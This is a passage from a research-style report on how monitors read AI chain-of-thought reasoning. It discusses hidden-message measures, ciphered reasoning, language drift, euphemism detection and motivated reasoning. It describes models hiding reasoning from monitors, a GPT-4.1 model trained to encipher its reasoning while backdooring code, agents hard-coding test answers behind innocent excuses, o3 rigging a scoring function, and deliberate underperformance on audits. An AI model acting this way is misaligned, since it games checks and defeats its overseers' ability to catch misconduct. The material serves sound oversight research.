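To measure this, an auditor chooses a task with known answers and gives it to both readers, once with the text and once without. One reader is the decoder. When a model is suspected of hiding reasoning in its own chain of thought, the decoder is the model itself. The other is a trusted outsider of similar ability. For each reader, the usable information in the text is

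I = (best score with the text) − (best score without it)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

Δ = I_decoder − I_outsider

Dividing by the decoder's gain gives the normalised gap, which has a maximum of 1:

Δ / I_decoder = 1 − I_outsider / I_decoder

Suppose both readers answer 50% of the questions correctly without the text. With it, the decoder reaches 90% and the outsider 60%. The text raises the decoder's accuracy by 40 points and the outsider's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the outsider missed three quarters of the benefit the decoder got.

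The researchers first tested the measure on a difference between readers that they had created. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote solutions to school maths problems. One copy of the model then answered the problems using the original solutions, to represent a reader with the key. Another copy received versions in which a simple cipher had replaced some of the words. The researchers wrote the numbers in these versions as words so that the cipher would affect them too.

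| Share of words in cipher | Decoder's gain (points) | Outsider's gain (points) | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 59 | −1 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 59 | 56 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 59 | 35 | 24 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 59 | 7 | 52 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 59 | 0 | 59 | 1.00 |

The gap was near zero for clean text and at its maximum when the outsider could use nothing, as it should be. Enciphering a fifth of the words hardly reduced the outsider's performance, presumably because it could work out those words from context. When the researchers left the numbers as digits, the normalised gap on the maths and multiple-choice questions never exceeded about 0.15, even with every word in cipher. A model can therefore still get most of what it needs for a particular task from text that looks unreadable to a person.

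In the experiment with inserted remarks about being under evaluation, the gap with every word in cipher was only 2.5 points for answering multiple-choice questions, but 37 points for detecting the remarks.

The gap also depends on which model is the outsider. With clean solutions to the maths problems, a smaller Qwen model improved from 15% to 93%, a gain of 78 points. Its final score was close to the larger model's, but it started much lower, so the gap was −19 points. A weak outsider can also produce a misleadingly positive gap if it fails to understand text that contains nothing hidden. The researchers suggest comparing several outsiders, since a gap that persists with capable ones is better evidence of steganography.

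A more realistic test shows how hard it is to find an equally able outsider. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it inserted a backdoor (a hidden flaw that a secret input activates) into a program. The audit task was to recover the secret input from the reasoning.

| Training examples | Trained model's gain (points) | GPT-5's gain (points) | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
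|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48 | 33 | 15 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 87 | 30 | 56 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 1.00 |

With 5,000 examples, an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 gained 78 points from the same enciphered text, far more than the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help them read each other's ciphers, or that newer models may have stricter guardrails. If guardrails are the reason, GPT-5 gained less partly because it refused to decode text it could have decoded.

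The last row shows that the normalised gap can mislead. The gap reached its maximum after 6,000 examples, but by then the trained model could recover the secret only about a quarter of the time. A normalised gap of 1 means that the outsider got nothing from the text, but the decoder may have got very little too. Anyone reporting the gap should also report the decoder's gain.

The choice of audit task also determines whether the gap measures how well a scheme hides a message's content or its existence. If half of a set of letters contain hidden messages and the task is to say which ones, the decoder always knows, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. With the scheme in which one letter in fifteen is detectable, the best possible outsider reaches 53%, and the normalised gap is 0.93. With a plain cipher, the outsider recognises every enciphered letter and also reaches 100%, so the gap is zero.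 If the task is instead to recover the escape plan, an outsider who can't break the cipher gains nothing, and the normalised gap is 1.

The measure can't rule out every hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, there could be a hidden message that leaves the gap at zero on all of them but would produce a gap on some other task. Such a message has to be irrelevant to every task on the list, so fewer messages can escape as tasks are added. A message can also escape if it becomes useful only in circumstances the audit doesn't cover. A model with information about how the audit works could also make the gap look smaller by deliberately doing badly when given its own text.

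### Text that needs no key

None of these tests measured the gap for an agent's excuses, so the gap for semantic camouflage can only be inferred. The gap arises when one reader can decode something that another can't. Camouflage has nothing to decode, so an equally able outsider should get as much from the text as the agent that wrote it, and the gap should be close to zero even when the wording fools the monitor.

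In the delivery example, the audit task might be to predict whether the function will calculate the right charge for a twenty-first order. If the agent plainly admits to storing the answers, both readers' accuracy rises from 50% to nearly 100%, and the gap is zero. If the ordinary-sounding account leaves both readers no better at predicting the result, the gap is again zero, and the normalised gap is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. A low gap is therefore no evidence that a monitor will judge the text correctly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates a monitor's failure to interpret an agent's reasoning from its failure to judge conduct it has understood. The steganographic gap can measure only failures of interpretation.

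The closest evidence for the inference comes from the later loan experiment. The slanted summaries raised the trained model's accuracy at predicting the loan decision by 11 points and an untrained copy's by about twice as much. Neither model could recover the applicant's nationality from the summary, although nationality had determined its tone.

Another experiment by the same researchers complicates this. They taught a larger Qwen model six conventions for signalling nationality in loan summaries. Two used layout, two used wording and two used the framing of facts. The model that knew a convention always made the "correct" decision. A model that didn't know it, trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, scored 27 to 52 points lower. The gaps for the two framing conventions were 28 and 48 points, even though the summaries were in plain English. One of these conventions was to present an applicant's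 education and job as strengths or weaknesses according to nationality.

Readable framing can therefore produce a large gap between a reader that has learned what the slant signals and one that hasn't. Some of that gap may come from the outsider's training, since it would have learned from ordinary summaries to decide based on the applicant's finances and pay little attention to slant. Unfamiliar style did lower the outsider's accuracy on one of the layout conventions, where it rose from 48% to 65% after the outsider restated each summary in its own style.

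A slant with a privately learned meaning is closer to steganography than to camouflage, because the reader needs to know the convention. By contrast, an agent's excuse for hard-coding succeeds only if the monitor takes it at face value, so a private convention would not help.

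## Why unreadable text attracts attention, and when it stops doing so

Simmons's warden could stop a letter in cipher without knowing what it said. A monitor can likewise flag a chain of thought it can't understand, because unreadable text is itself suspicious. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) used a monitor of this kind, GPT-5-mini, to score answers from 1 to 10 on whether they seemed to contain anything that was there for a reason other than the task. The monitor gave high scores to conspicuous insertions, even though it had no key to them, but low scores to most of the subtler ways of hiding information that were tested.

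Unlike the warden's honest prisoners, however, honest AI agents sometimes write unreadable text, and the rule becomes less useful the more often they do.

### How much an unreadable run reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how quickly the value falls. Suppose that misconduct occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and that 20% of bad runs contain unreadable text. These figures and the ones below are invented. The probability that an unreadable run is bad is

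P(bad | unreadable) = P(unreadable | bad) × P(bad) / P(unreadable)

If 0.1% of honest runs also contain unreadable text, this comes to

(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.17

The table gives the same calculation as counts in a million runs, of which 1,000 are bad.

| Share of honest runs with unreadable text | Bad runs with unreadable text | Honest runs with unreadable text | Chance that an unreadable run is bad |
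|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 17% |
| 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 2% |
| 5% | 200 | 49,950 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 199,800 | 0.1% |

In the top row, an investigator can expect to find one bad run among every six unreadable ones. If 5% of honest runs contain unreadable text, the figure is one in about 250. At 20%, honest and bad runs contain unreadable text equally often, so it is no evidence, and the probability of misconduct stays at its starting value of 1 in 1,000.

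The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. Unreadable text is 200 times as common in bad runs as in honest ones in the top row, but only 4 times as common when 5% of honest runs have it. A ratio of 4 can still be useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose half of bad runs and 5% of honest runs open a test file they didn't need, whether or not their text is readable. An unreadable run that also opened the file would have a 67% chance of being bad in the top row, but only about a 4% chance if 5% of honest runs had unreadable text.

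Readable text offers little reassurance in any of these cases. Of the 1,000 bad runs, 800 are entirely readable, so a readable run has at least a 0.08% chance of being bad, compared with 0.1% for all runs.

### How honest reasoning drifts

The real rate for honest runs is hard to establish, partly because several leading developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. There is better evidence on what makes reasoning harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. Language drift is their term for a model's writing moving away from the way people write. They define it as

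LD(π) = average over questions x of D(P_human(· | x) || π(· | x))

where π is the model, P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce, and D is the relative entropy that Cachin used to compare hidden messages with ordinary ones.

They proved that this kind of training puts no limit on drift, since the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, does limit drift, because the model's language has to stay close to that of the examples. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and concluded that developers may have to give up some performance to keep reasoning monitorable.

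That last conclusion goes further than the proof supports. The measure covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would count as infinitely far from people, because people make mistakes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that it still counts, because if the same reasoning leads people to wrong answers and a model to right ones, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. But a model could also improve by writing clear, correct reasoning that people seldom produce, which a monitor could still understand.

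Calculating drift directly would require the full distribution of human language, which nobody has, so the researchers measured how legible the reasoning was to other models. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems, running each training method five times per model. They then cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models saw the partial reasoning but not the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

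The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. Qwen's showed almost no difference. The researchers think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop writing after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to discover something new. That is plausible, but with only three models, the cause could also be some other difference between them.

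The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Copies of the same model trained separately with reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's reasoning than fine-tuned copies. A developer therefore can't assume that a model closely related to the agent will monitor it well.

But this drift was mild. In one sample, the Llama model treated a $100 grooming bill as the cost of the dog and still got the right answer. A person can follow that easily, and the outside readers were models with only about a billion parameters or fewer, so a stronger monitor would probably have followed the reasoning better. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding only the answer can make reasoning harder to follow, but it doesn't measure how often a capable monitor fails to follow a large agent's honest reasoning.

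Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 larger, openly available models. They gave weaker models progressively longer portions to finish, using only problems that all the large models had solved. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models slightly less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the top four for accuracy, ranked first, so capable models can write reasoning that weaker ones can use. Low usefulness often comes from skipped steps, which might make a monitor less accurate without making the text look strange.

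The rate can also change abruptly between models from the same developer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* quoted figures for OpenAI's coding models from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. About 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a multilingual monitor could read many of them. But an alarm tuned to GPT-5's rate would have gone off far more often on the newer model, even if the newer model behaved no worse.

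### The strange vocabulary of o3

The best-known example of odd reasoning came from OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Its chain of thought contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and it sometimes repeated a word more than ten times. According to the LessWrong discussion, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, lists six possible causes of the strange words, which could overlap. The words might be a more efficient private language. They might have no use, but have been learned because they happened to appear in successful attempts and training rewarded everything in those attempts. They might help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. They might also result from gradual drift, from conflict between different tendencies in the model, or from deliberate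 concealment, which is the only cause that would make them direct evidence of bad intent.

One way to distinguish these causes is to delete the words and see whether the model does worse. Performance should fall sharply if the words carry meaning and hardly change if they are superstition. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from several models' reasoning hurt performance considerably. This doesn't settle the question. A model may also do worse because the edited text is unlike anything it would normally write, or because it has fewer steps in which to compute, whatever the deleted words meant.

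OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during training, before any safety training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or overseeing it. These words look ordinary, so researchers needed extensive manual review to find them, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions", which may have meant little, stood out. A monitor that relies on odd wording would therefore have missed some references to oversight.

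In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had worked on the published study of o3 said that the extreme repetition seemed to come almost entirely from the later safety training. He expected rewards for correct answers to cause shifts in meaning by default, and suspected that models with clearer reasoning had received some training to keep it readable. Another participant replied that many other developers' models, including more capable ones, wrote much closer to ordinary English, so o3's writing was probably an accident of one company's training. He added that if hidden training could explain every readable model, no observation could count against the claim that meanings shift by default. Neither could settle the question without knowing how the other developers had trained their models.

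The answer affects how useful an alarm for unreadable text will be. If o3's unreadable text was an accident, developers can fix the problem, and such text will become rare and suspicious again. If drift is the default, honest reasoning will get harder to read as developers do more of this training, unless they counteract the drift.

For o3, the odd words were poor evidence of misconduct. They were more common when the model answered graduate-level science questions, where it had no obvious reason to hide anything, than in tests designed to reveal deception. The comparison is between types of task, so it doesn't show whether the words were more common in dishonest runs than in honest ones.

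### Thinking in a code

Besides attracting attention, encoding adds work for the agent, which has to reason in the code. Encoding a finished plan requires only translation, but an agent that uses its chain of thought as scratch memory must read back each coded step, work out the next one and encode that too.

Schulz and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by comparing three abilities: hiding given values in ordinary-looking text, working through a problem in openly unreadable text, and working through a problem inside ordinary-looking text. The problems involved tracking something through a series of changes, such as a ball under one of five cups. The models wrote their working in their answers, with their usual reasoning switched off, so that a failure would reflect a lack of ability rather than poor control over the chain of thought.

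| How the models learned | Hiding given values | Reasoning in openly unreadable text | Reasoning inside ordinary-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples, eight models | Several succeeded | Only GPT-5.5 did better than with no written reasoning | None did better than with no written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning, one mid-sized Qwen model | About 100 training steps | Almost immediately | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% |
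| Fine-tuning, six models | 300 to 2,100 steps | Within 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in six of eleven trials, and not within the training budget in the other five |

When concealed reasoning failed, the model usually encoded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers think it had worked out those values internally and written them down, but could not use the text as memory for the rest. They suggest that reading the code, calculating, encoding and writing a convincing cover text may be too much to do at once.

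Other work also suggests that encoding hurts performance more on harder tasks. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text they had to produce became more complex. OpenAI found that models had less control over their chains of thought when they reasoned for longer. Schulz and colleagues also set problems much simpler than planning a real attack, which might take hundreds of dependent steps.

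This difficulty is therefore a much better defence against concealed reasoning than against openly unreadable reasoning. With training, models learned to reason in an obvious code faster than they learned to hide a simple message. A monitor can notice an obvious code because the text looks wrong, but this protection is weak if honest text looks wrong too.

Even concealed reasoning became easy on one task, whose answer contained many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 learned it from instructions and examples alone. It followed a sequence for 24 steps and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written reasoning. A smaller model learned it through about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. Schulz and colleagues note that real agent transcripts are full of arbitrary choices and recommend that monitors examine them closely. They tested the most advanced models only with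 instructions and examples, the weakest of their methods, so training those models might produce better results.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models compress passages into a form that people often found hard to read, but that models could still use to answer questions, recover details and do some reasoning. The compression relied on abilities that models already had, so a capable automated monitor may be able to read text that a human reviewer struggles with. The text was also easy to notice, because it was much less predictable to several language models than either the original passages or ordinary summaries. A monitor could check for that without understanding the text.

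*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats readability to people as a lower bound on readability to a monitor, because a good monitor should be able to read any text that people can follow and may also understand text that they can't. The Bayes calculation should therefore use the share of runs that the monitor can't read, which may be much smaller than the share that its operators can't read.

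### When the alarm loses its value

A company can also lose the advantage if it gets more alarms than its staff can investigate. Suppose its agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 10 runs are bad, and 2 of the bad runs contain unreadable text. If 0.1% of honest runs are also unreadable, staff receive about 12 alarms a day and can investigate them all. At 5%, they receive about 500. If they have time for 150 and choose them at random, they will miss, on average, 70% of the bad runs that the monitor flagged. They will also open about 250 files for every bad one they find, and after weeks of this they will probably start closing files without much thought.

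The company might then tell the monitor to ignore anything it can't read and judge the rest. This removes the false alarms but lets an agent hide its plans in unreadable text. In the delivery example, the monitor would have only the code to judge, and a list of twenty stored results can look legitimate. Encoding would then hide the plan as well as leaving it out of the chain of thought would, and the agent could still use the text as memory.

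The case for ignoring odd wording is reasonable for a model like o3, which often used it in innocent work, but much weaker for a model that normally writes clear English. An operator can tell which situation applies by counting how often the monitor fails to read runs that people have checked and found harmless. The operator has to repeat the count whenever the model changes.

Developers can also weaken the signal through training. Schulz argued in his 2025 roadmap that penalising a model for all suspicious or incomprehensible reasoning might teach it to hide its thoughts in innocent-looking text. He made a similar point about the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its original style during reinforcement learning. The penalty may limit obvious drift, but it could make steganography more likely because it would not apply to changes of meaning within conventional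 sentences.

If that happened, unreadable text could become rare and still not be evidence of a bad run. In the top row of the table, 0.1% of honest runs and 20% of bad runs contain unreadable text. If training reduced the 20% to 0.1%, a run with unreadable text would be no more likely to be bad than any other run, and 999 of the 1,000 bad runs would contain only text the monitor could read.

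## Why ordinary-sounding wording passes

A monitor that can read every word of an agent's reasoning still has to infer the agent's purpose, because the transcript doesn't record it directly. The monitor often relies on the agent's own account, and the agent can accurately describe everything it did while misstating why.

### The same code for different purposes

Programmers often have good reasons to store results in a table. If the delivery company had agreed fixed charges for twenty regular orders, it would want a function that recognised those orders and returned the agreed charges. A programmer might also temporarily store twenty expected results to test the rest of a system before writing the pricing rule. In either case, the code could be identical to the agent's hard-coded function. The agent's version is misconduct because it stored the answers to avoid writing the pricing rule.

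Some actions are much harder to explain innocently. When o3 edited a scoring function so that every submission passed, hardly any explanation could have made that acceptable, so a monitor could have judged it from the action alone. A monitor's verdict depends more on the agent's explanation when the action has more possible innocent explanations.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight that explanation deserves. In terms of odds,

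odds(bad | code, account) = odds(bad | code) × P(account | bad, code) / P(account | honest, code)

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the runs that produce such a table are bad, so the odds of misconduct based on the code alone are 1 to 1. A monitor's estimate might rest on the assumption that 60% of honest agents would describe the table as a sensible way to handle known cases, but only 6% of dishonest agents would. The description would then lower the estimated odds of misconduct to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If dishonest agents actually write the description as often as honest ones, it is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 50%.

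The monitor's assumption is reasonable because models have often admitted to cheating in plain English. As long as they do, an innocent explanation is evidence of innocence. Once dishonest agents give innocent explanations too, the monitor understands what the agent did but misjudges it, a mistake that researchers call elicitation error.

### Checking the account against the record

A monitor can look for contradictions between what an agent wrote and what it did. This can catch an agent that lies about its actions, such as the coding model that described a general solution and then hard-coded the tests. The check would miss an agent that misstates only its purpose, as the delivery agent did, because its account of its actions is accurate.

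| What the agent writes | What the monitor can compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It opened the test file | The log of its commands | Match |
| It stored the charges for twenty orders | The code | Match |
| All twenty tests pass | The test output | Match |
| It stored the charges to handle known cases reliably | Nothing that records the agent's purpose | No contradiction |

The first three statements are true. The fourth is false, but nothing in the record conflicts with it, because an honest agent could have taken the same steps. A longer account with more accurate detail would match the record in more places. If the monitor treats each match as a sign of honesty, its confidence in the account will rise, even though none of the matches is evidence about the agent's purpose.

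*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found in a controlled test that innocent-sounding reasoning cut the catch rate from 96% to 4% in cases where only the reasoning gave the misconduct away. The catch rate did not fall that far with live agents.

A monitor can do somewhat better by considering what else an honest agent would do. An agent trying to handle known orders reliably would presumably also have written a rule for all the others, and the delivery function has no such rule. This comparison works because the company's request was clear. If the company had asked only for code that passes the tests, or if the agent had added a crude rule that gave wrong charges, the monitor would again have to judge whether the agent was cheating or had honestly tried. Evidence from outside the transcript would be more useful than this comparison.

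### How well models recognise euphemisms

Large language models are trained on text containing many euphemisms, so one might expect them to recognize what a flattering description hides. The closest large body of evidence comes from studies of people who disguise what they mean.

Karpov compared the loan summaries to dog whistles, a common disguise. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, give the example of "soy", which usually refers to the bean but can also be an insult implying that a man is liberal and weak. The innocent meaning gives the speaker plausible deniability, much as the honest uses of stored values do for the delivery agent. In a test with 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, the best of four models, all now well out of date, correctly judged whether one was present 87% of the time, compared with 67% for crowdworkers.

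In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of disguises. Two trained annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 to find the coded posts. With four examples and no further guidance, the models caught 60% to 72% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of the rest. When the prompt also described eleven ways of disguising meaning, they caught 73% to 80% and wrongly flagged 10% to 14% of the rest.

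The extra guidance helped much more with some disguises than with others. The table gives GPT-5.4's catch rates for four of the eleven types.

| Type of disguise | Posts | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and similar rules | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Altered spelling | 151 | 79% | 94% |
| Euphemism, roundabout description and vagueness | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Existing words or symbols with an agreed second meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |

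Without the descriptions, GPT-5.4 caught ciphers slightly less often than euphemisms, so unreadable text was not automatically easier to detect. With the descriptions, it caught nearly all the ciphers but still missed about a quarter of the posts with euphemisms. This is probably because a cipher looks odd wherever it appears, so a model can find it once it has been told what to look for. A description of euphemism helps less because the same phrase may be a disguise in one post and literal in another.

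The comparison between types is rough. Some posts contained more than one type, so the model could have caught a post because of a different disguise. The researchers also sorted the disguises using the same scheme they described to the model, which may have inflated the gains. But *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of Chinese-language Google Maps reviews, found a similar pattern. When asked to identify the types of coded language in each review, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.74 for ciphers and 0.47 for ordinary phrases that sound like something else, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Only 47 reviews contained ciphers.

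As this report uses the terms, only the euphemism row shows semantic camouflage. Using words with an agreed second meaning is steganography if the post looks normal.

Even the euphemism results cover only part of a monitor's job. A person who writes a euphemism for a banned topic usually wants some readers to understand it, so it has another meaning to find. The delivery agent's excuse isn't meant to convey a hidden meaning to anyone. A monitor could recognise that "known cases" means the twenty test orders and still accept that storing their charges was good engineering.

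### Reasoning towards a fixed conclusion

An agent's account can also mislead when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. People who want to reach a particular conclusion often emphasise the reasons for it and play down the reasons against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can produce similar reasoning in a language model.

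Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five separate experiments. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, they rewarded it for always recommending one kind of option: the safe one, the risky one, the immediate reward, or the larger but delayed one. For each question, the model made sixteen attempts, each time writing out its reasoning and then its answer. The researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts, and repeated the process for ten rounds. Apart from requiring the right format, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

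The researchers then gave the trained models new questions, along with written principles that required the opposite behaviour. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate rewards received principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often. They usually reinterpreted the principles to support the trained behaviour rather than openly rejecting them. In one case, a model that was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit took the immediate reward, reasoning that it might not need the other option in a year. Another model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

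Two of the models had learned opposite preferences about risk. Each model's reasoning supported its learned preference even under principles that called for the opposite one, so training seems to have influenced the reasoning more than the merits of the question did.

The design may have encouraged this. In the four experiments on choices, the prompt asked the model to state the answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. The researchers therefore also tried just telling the models to follow the principles. The models did so more often on average, but in most of the experiments, compliance still fell and motivated reasoning still rose with training, though less smoothly.

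Some readers found the reasoning more convincing than others did. The researchers first asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how motivated it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same score as one of the researchers in 27 of 50 cases and came within one point in 46. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B did much worse, and the researchers disagreed with a large share of its verdicts.

They then used the untrained Llama as a monitor to judge whether each answer followed the principles, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning as well. In all five experiments, training increased the number of violations that the monitor flagged from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, its verdict changed in this way in no more than 2 of about 60 cases, however long the models had trained.

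Seeing the reasoning sometimes made the small monitor perform worse. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors usually do better with the chain of thought, but the two results are compatible. Here, the monitor could often detect the violation from the answer alone, and the reasoning contained an argument for overlooking it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Howe and Carroll counted cases in which the reasoning misled the monitor but did not compare them with any in which it helped. Training also made violations more common, which could explain some of the increase because the monitor had more violations to misjudge. They ran each experiment only once.

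The result for the larger monitor is encouraging, but that monitor was much more capable than the model it judged, and a developer may have no model with a similar advantage over its best agent. Howe and Carroll also argue that developers commonly use smaller models as monitors to save time and money. A small monitor could pass suspicious cases to a larger one, but it would not pass on a case if the agent's reasoning had led it to find nothing wrong.

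### Faithful and still misleading

A model might really reach its answer through biased reasoning that persuades it as it goes. Its chain of thought would then be a faithful record of that reasoning, and could be as persuasive to a monitor as it was to the model. Howe and Carroll therefore stress that the results don't establish that the models' reasoning was unfaithful, or that monitors would be safe if developers could make models write down how they really reached their answers.

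The delivery agent could be in this position. If training has often rewarded it for passing tests, it may conclude that stored answers are good engineering and act on that. A more faithful account of its reasoning wouldn't reveal a hidden plan, because it wouldn't have one. The error would be in the argument itself, so the monitor would have to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from what the company asked for.

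Howe and Carroll didn't measure whether their models' reasoning was faithful, so this is a point about what is possible. In other experiments, models seem to have been inclined towards an answer before they wrote anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with hints and examined cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Detectors that read a model's internal activations before it began to reason could predict whether the hint would change its answer. They were about as accurate as GPT-5-nano was after reading the whole chain of thought. That reasoning was both motivated and unfaithful, since it left out something that had determined the answer.

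### When the account leaves the reason out

An account that misstates an agent's purpose contains a false claim that a monitor could flag. Detection is harder when the account omits the real reason entirely, because the monitor then receives only ordinary considerations that seem to lead to the result.

Ordinary-sounding wording can get past a monitor without any attempt at concealment, and it may then be harder to detect. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared two ways of influencing seven reasoning models. In one, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail in passing, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices when the task was to choose a flight. In the other, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. The researchers then examined cases where the model's choice had changed,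 using a monitor based on GPT-5 that had been told exactly which detail to look for.

When the model was told to hide the influence, the monitor caught 60% to 94% of these cases across the four kinds of task, because the instructions tended to show up in the model's reasoning. This was probably because the model had to think about hiding the influence. When the detail was only a passing remark, the catch rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two kinds of task and 11 points lower in a third. It was about the same in the fourth, where the monitor caught most cases either way.

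A developer's well-meant instructions could make the problem worse. For everyday choices such as flights, the monitor caught only 16% of the cases in which a passing remark had changed the model's decision. Adding guidance that a developer might use to keep the model focused on relevant factors reduced this to as little as 5%. The remarks still influenced the decisions, but the guidance had removed evidence of this from the reasoning. The monitor could read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the remarks, but this limitation doesn't apply to the other four models in the study.

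### What the model needs its reasoning for

Korbak and colleagues' first reason for expecting chains of thought to be informative was that models need them for some tasks. In a 2025 paper, Emmons and colleagues used a similar idea to explain earlier monitoring failures. They argued that the models in those tests could have answered without writing out any reasoning, so what they wrote could be post-hoc rationalisation. On this view, written reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach its answer.

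Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* and found it too simple. A model may need its chain of thought to do a task but not to do what the monitor is looking for. The paper distinguishes four increasingly strict levels of necessity. The right-hand column applies them to the delivery agent's decision to cheat.

| Level | What the model needs its reasoning for | The delivery agent |
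|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | It could write the table of stored answers straight away |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to work out a complicated file format, but can decide to store the answers without any written steps |
| 2 | Processing the thing the monitor is looking for, at least as part of other reasoning | A preference for finishing quickly slightly affects many necessary steps, none of which is mainly about cheating |
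| 3.m | At least m consecutive steps devoted mainly to that thing | It has to plan the cheating through a long series of dependent steps |

A step here is one pass through the model, which produces one token. Even at the highest level, the model doesn't have to describe what it is doing and might write unrelated words while it computes.

The main experiment used a difficult medical task. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, such as age, sex and laboratory results. To measure the influence of sex, the researchers removed the sentence that stated it and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. Let p₁ be the rate with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it. The share of correct diagnoses that must have depended on sex is at least

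R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 62% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, R is 12/62, or about 19%. The true share could be higher, because sex might also influence some diagnoses that the model would have got right anyway.

The researchers then had another model read the chains of thought and judge whether they used the patient's sex in reaching the diagnosis. Merely repeating it from the patient's record didn't count. The monitorability score is

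M = min(1, share of correct diagnoses whose reasoning uses sex / R)

A score below 1 means the reasoning acknowledged the influence less often than the influence must have occurred. To rule out after-the-fact justification, the researchers included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought.

In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, but this was almost never acknowledged in the reasoning, and the score was close to zero. The result was similar for a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, which influenced at least 24% of the correct diagnoses. These percentages are averages over cases where the fact changed the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't show how often the fact matters across all patients.

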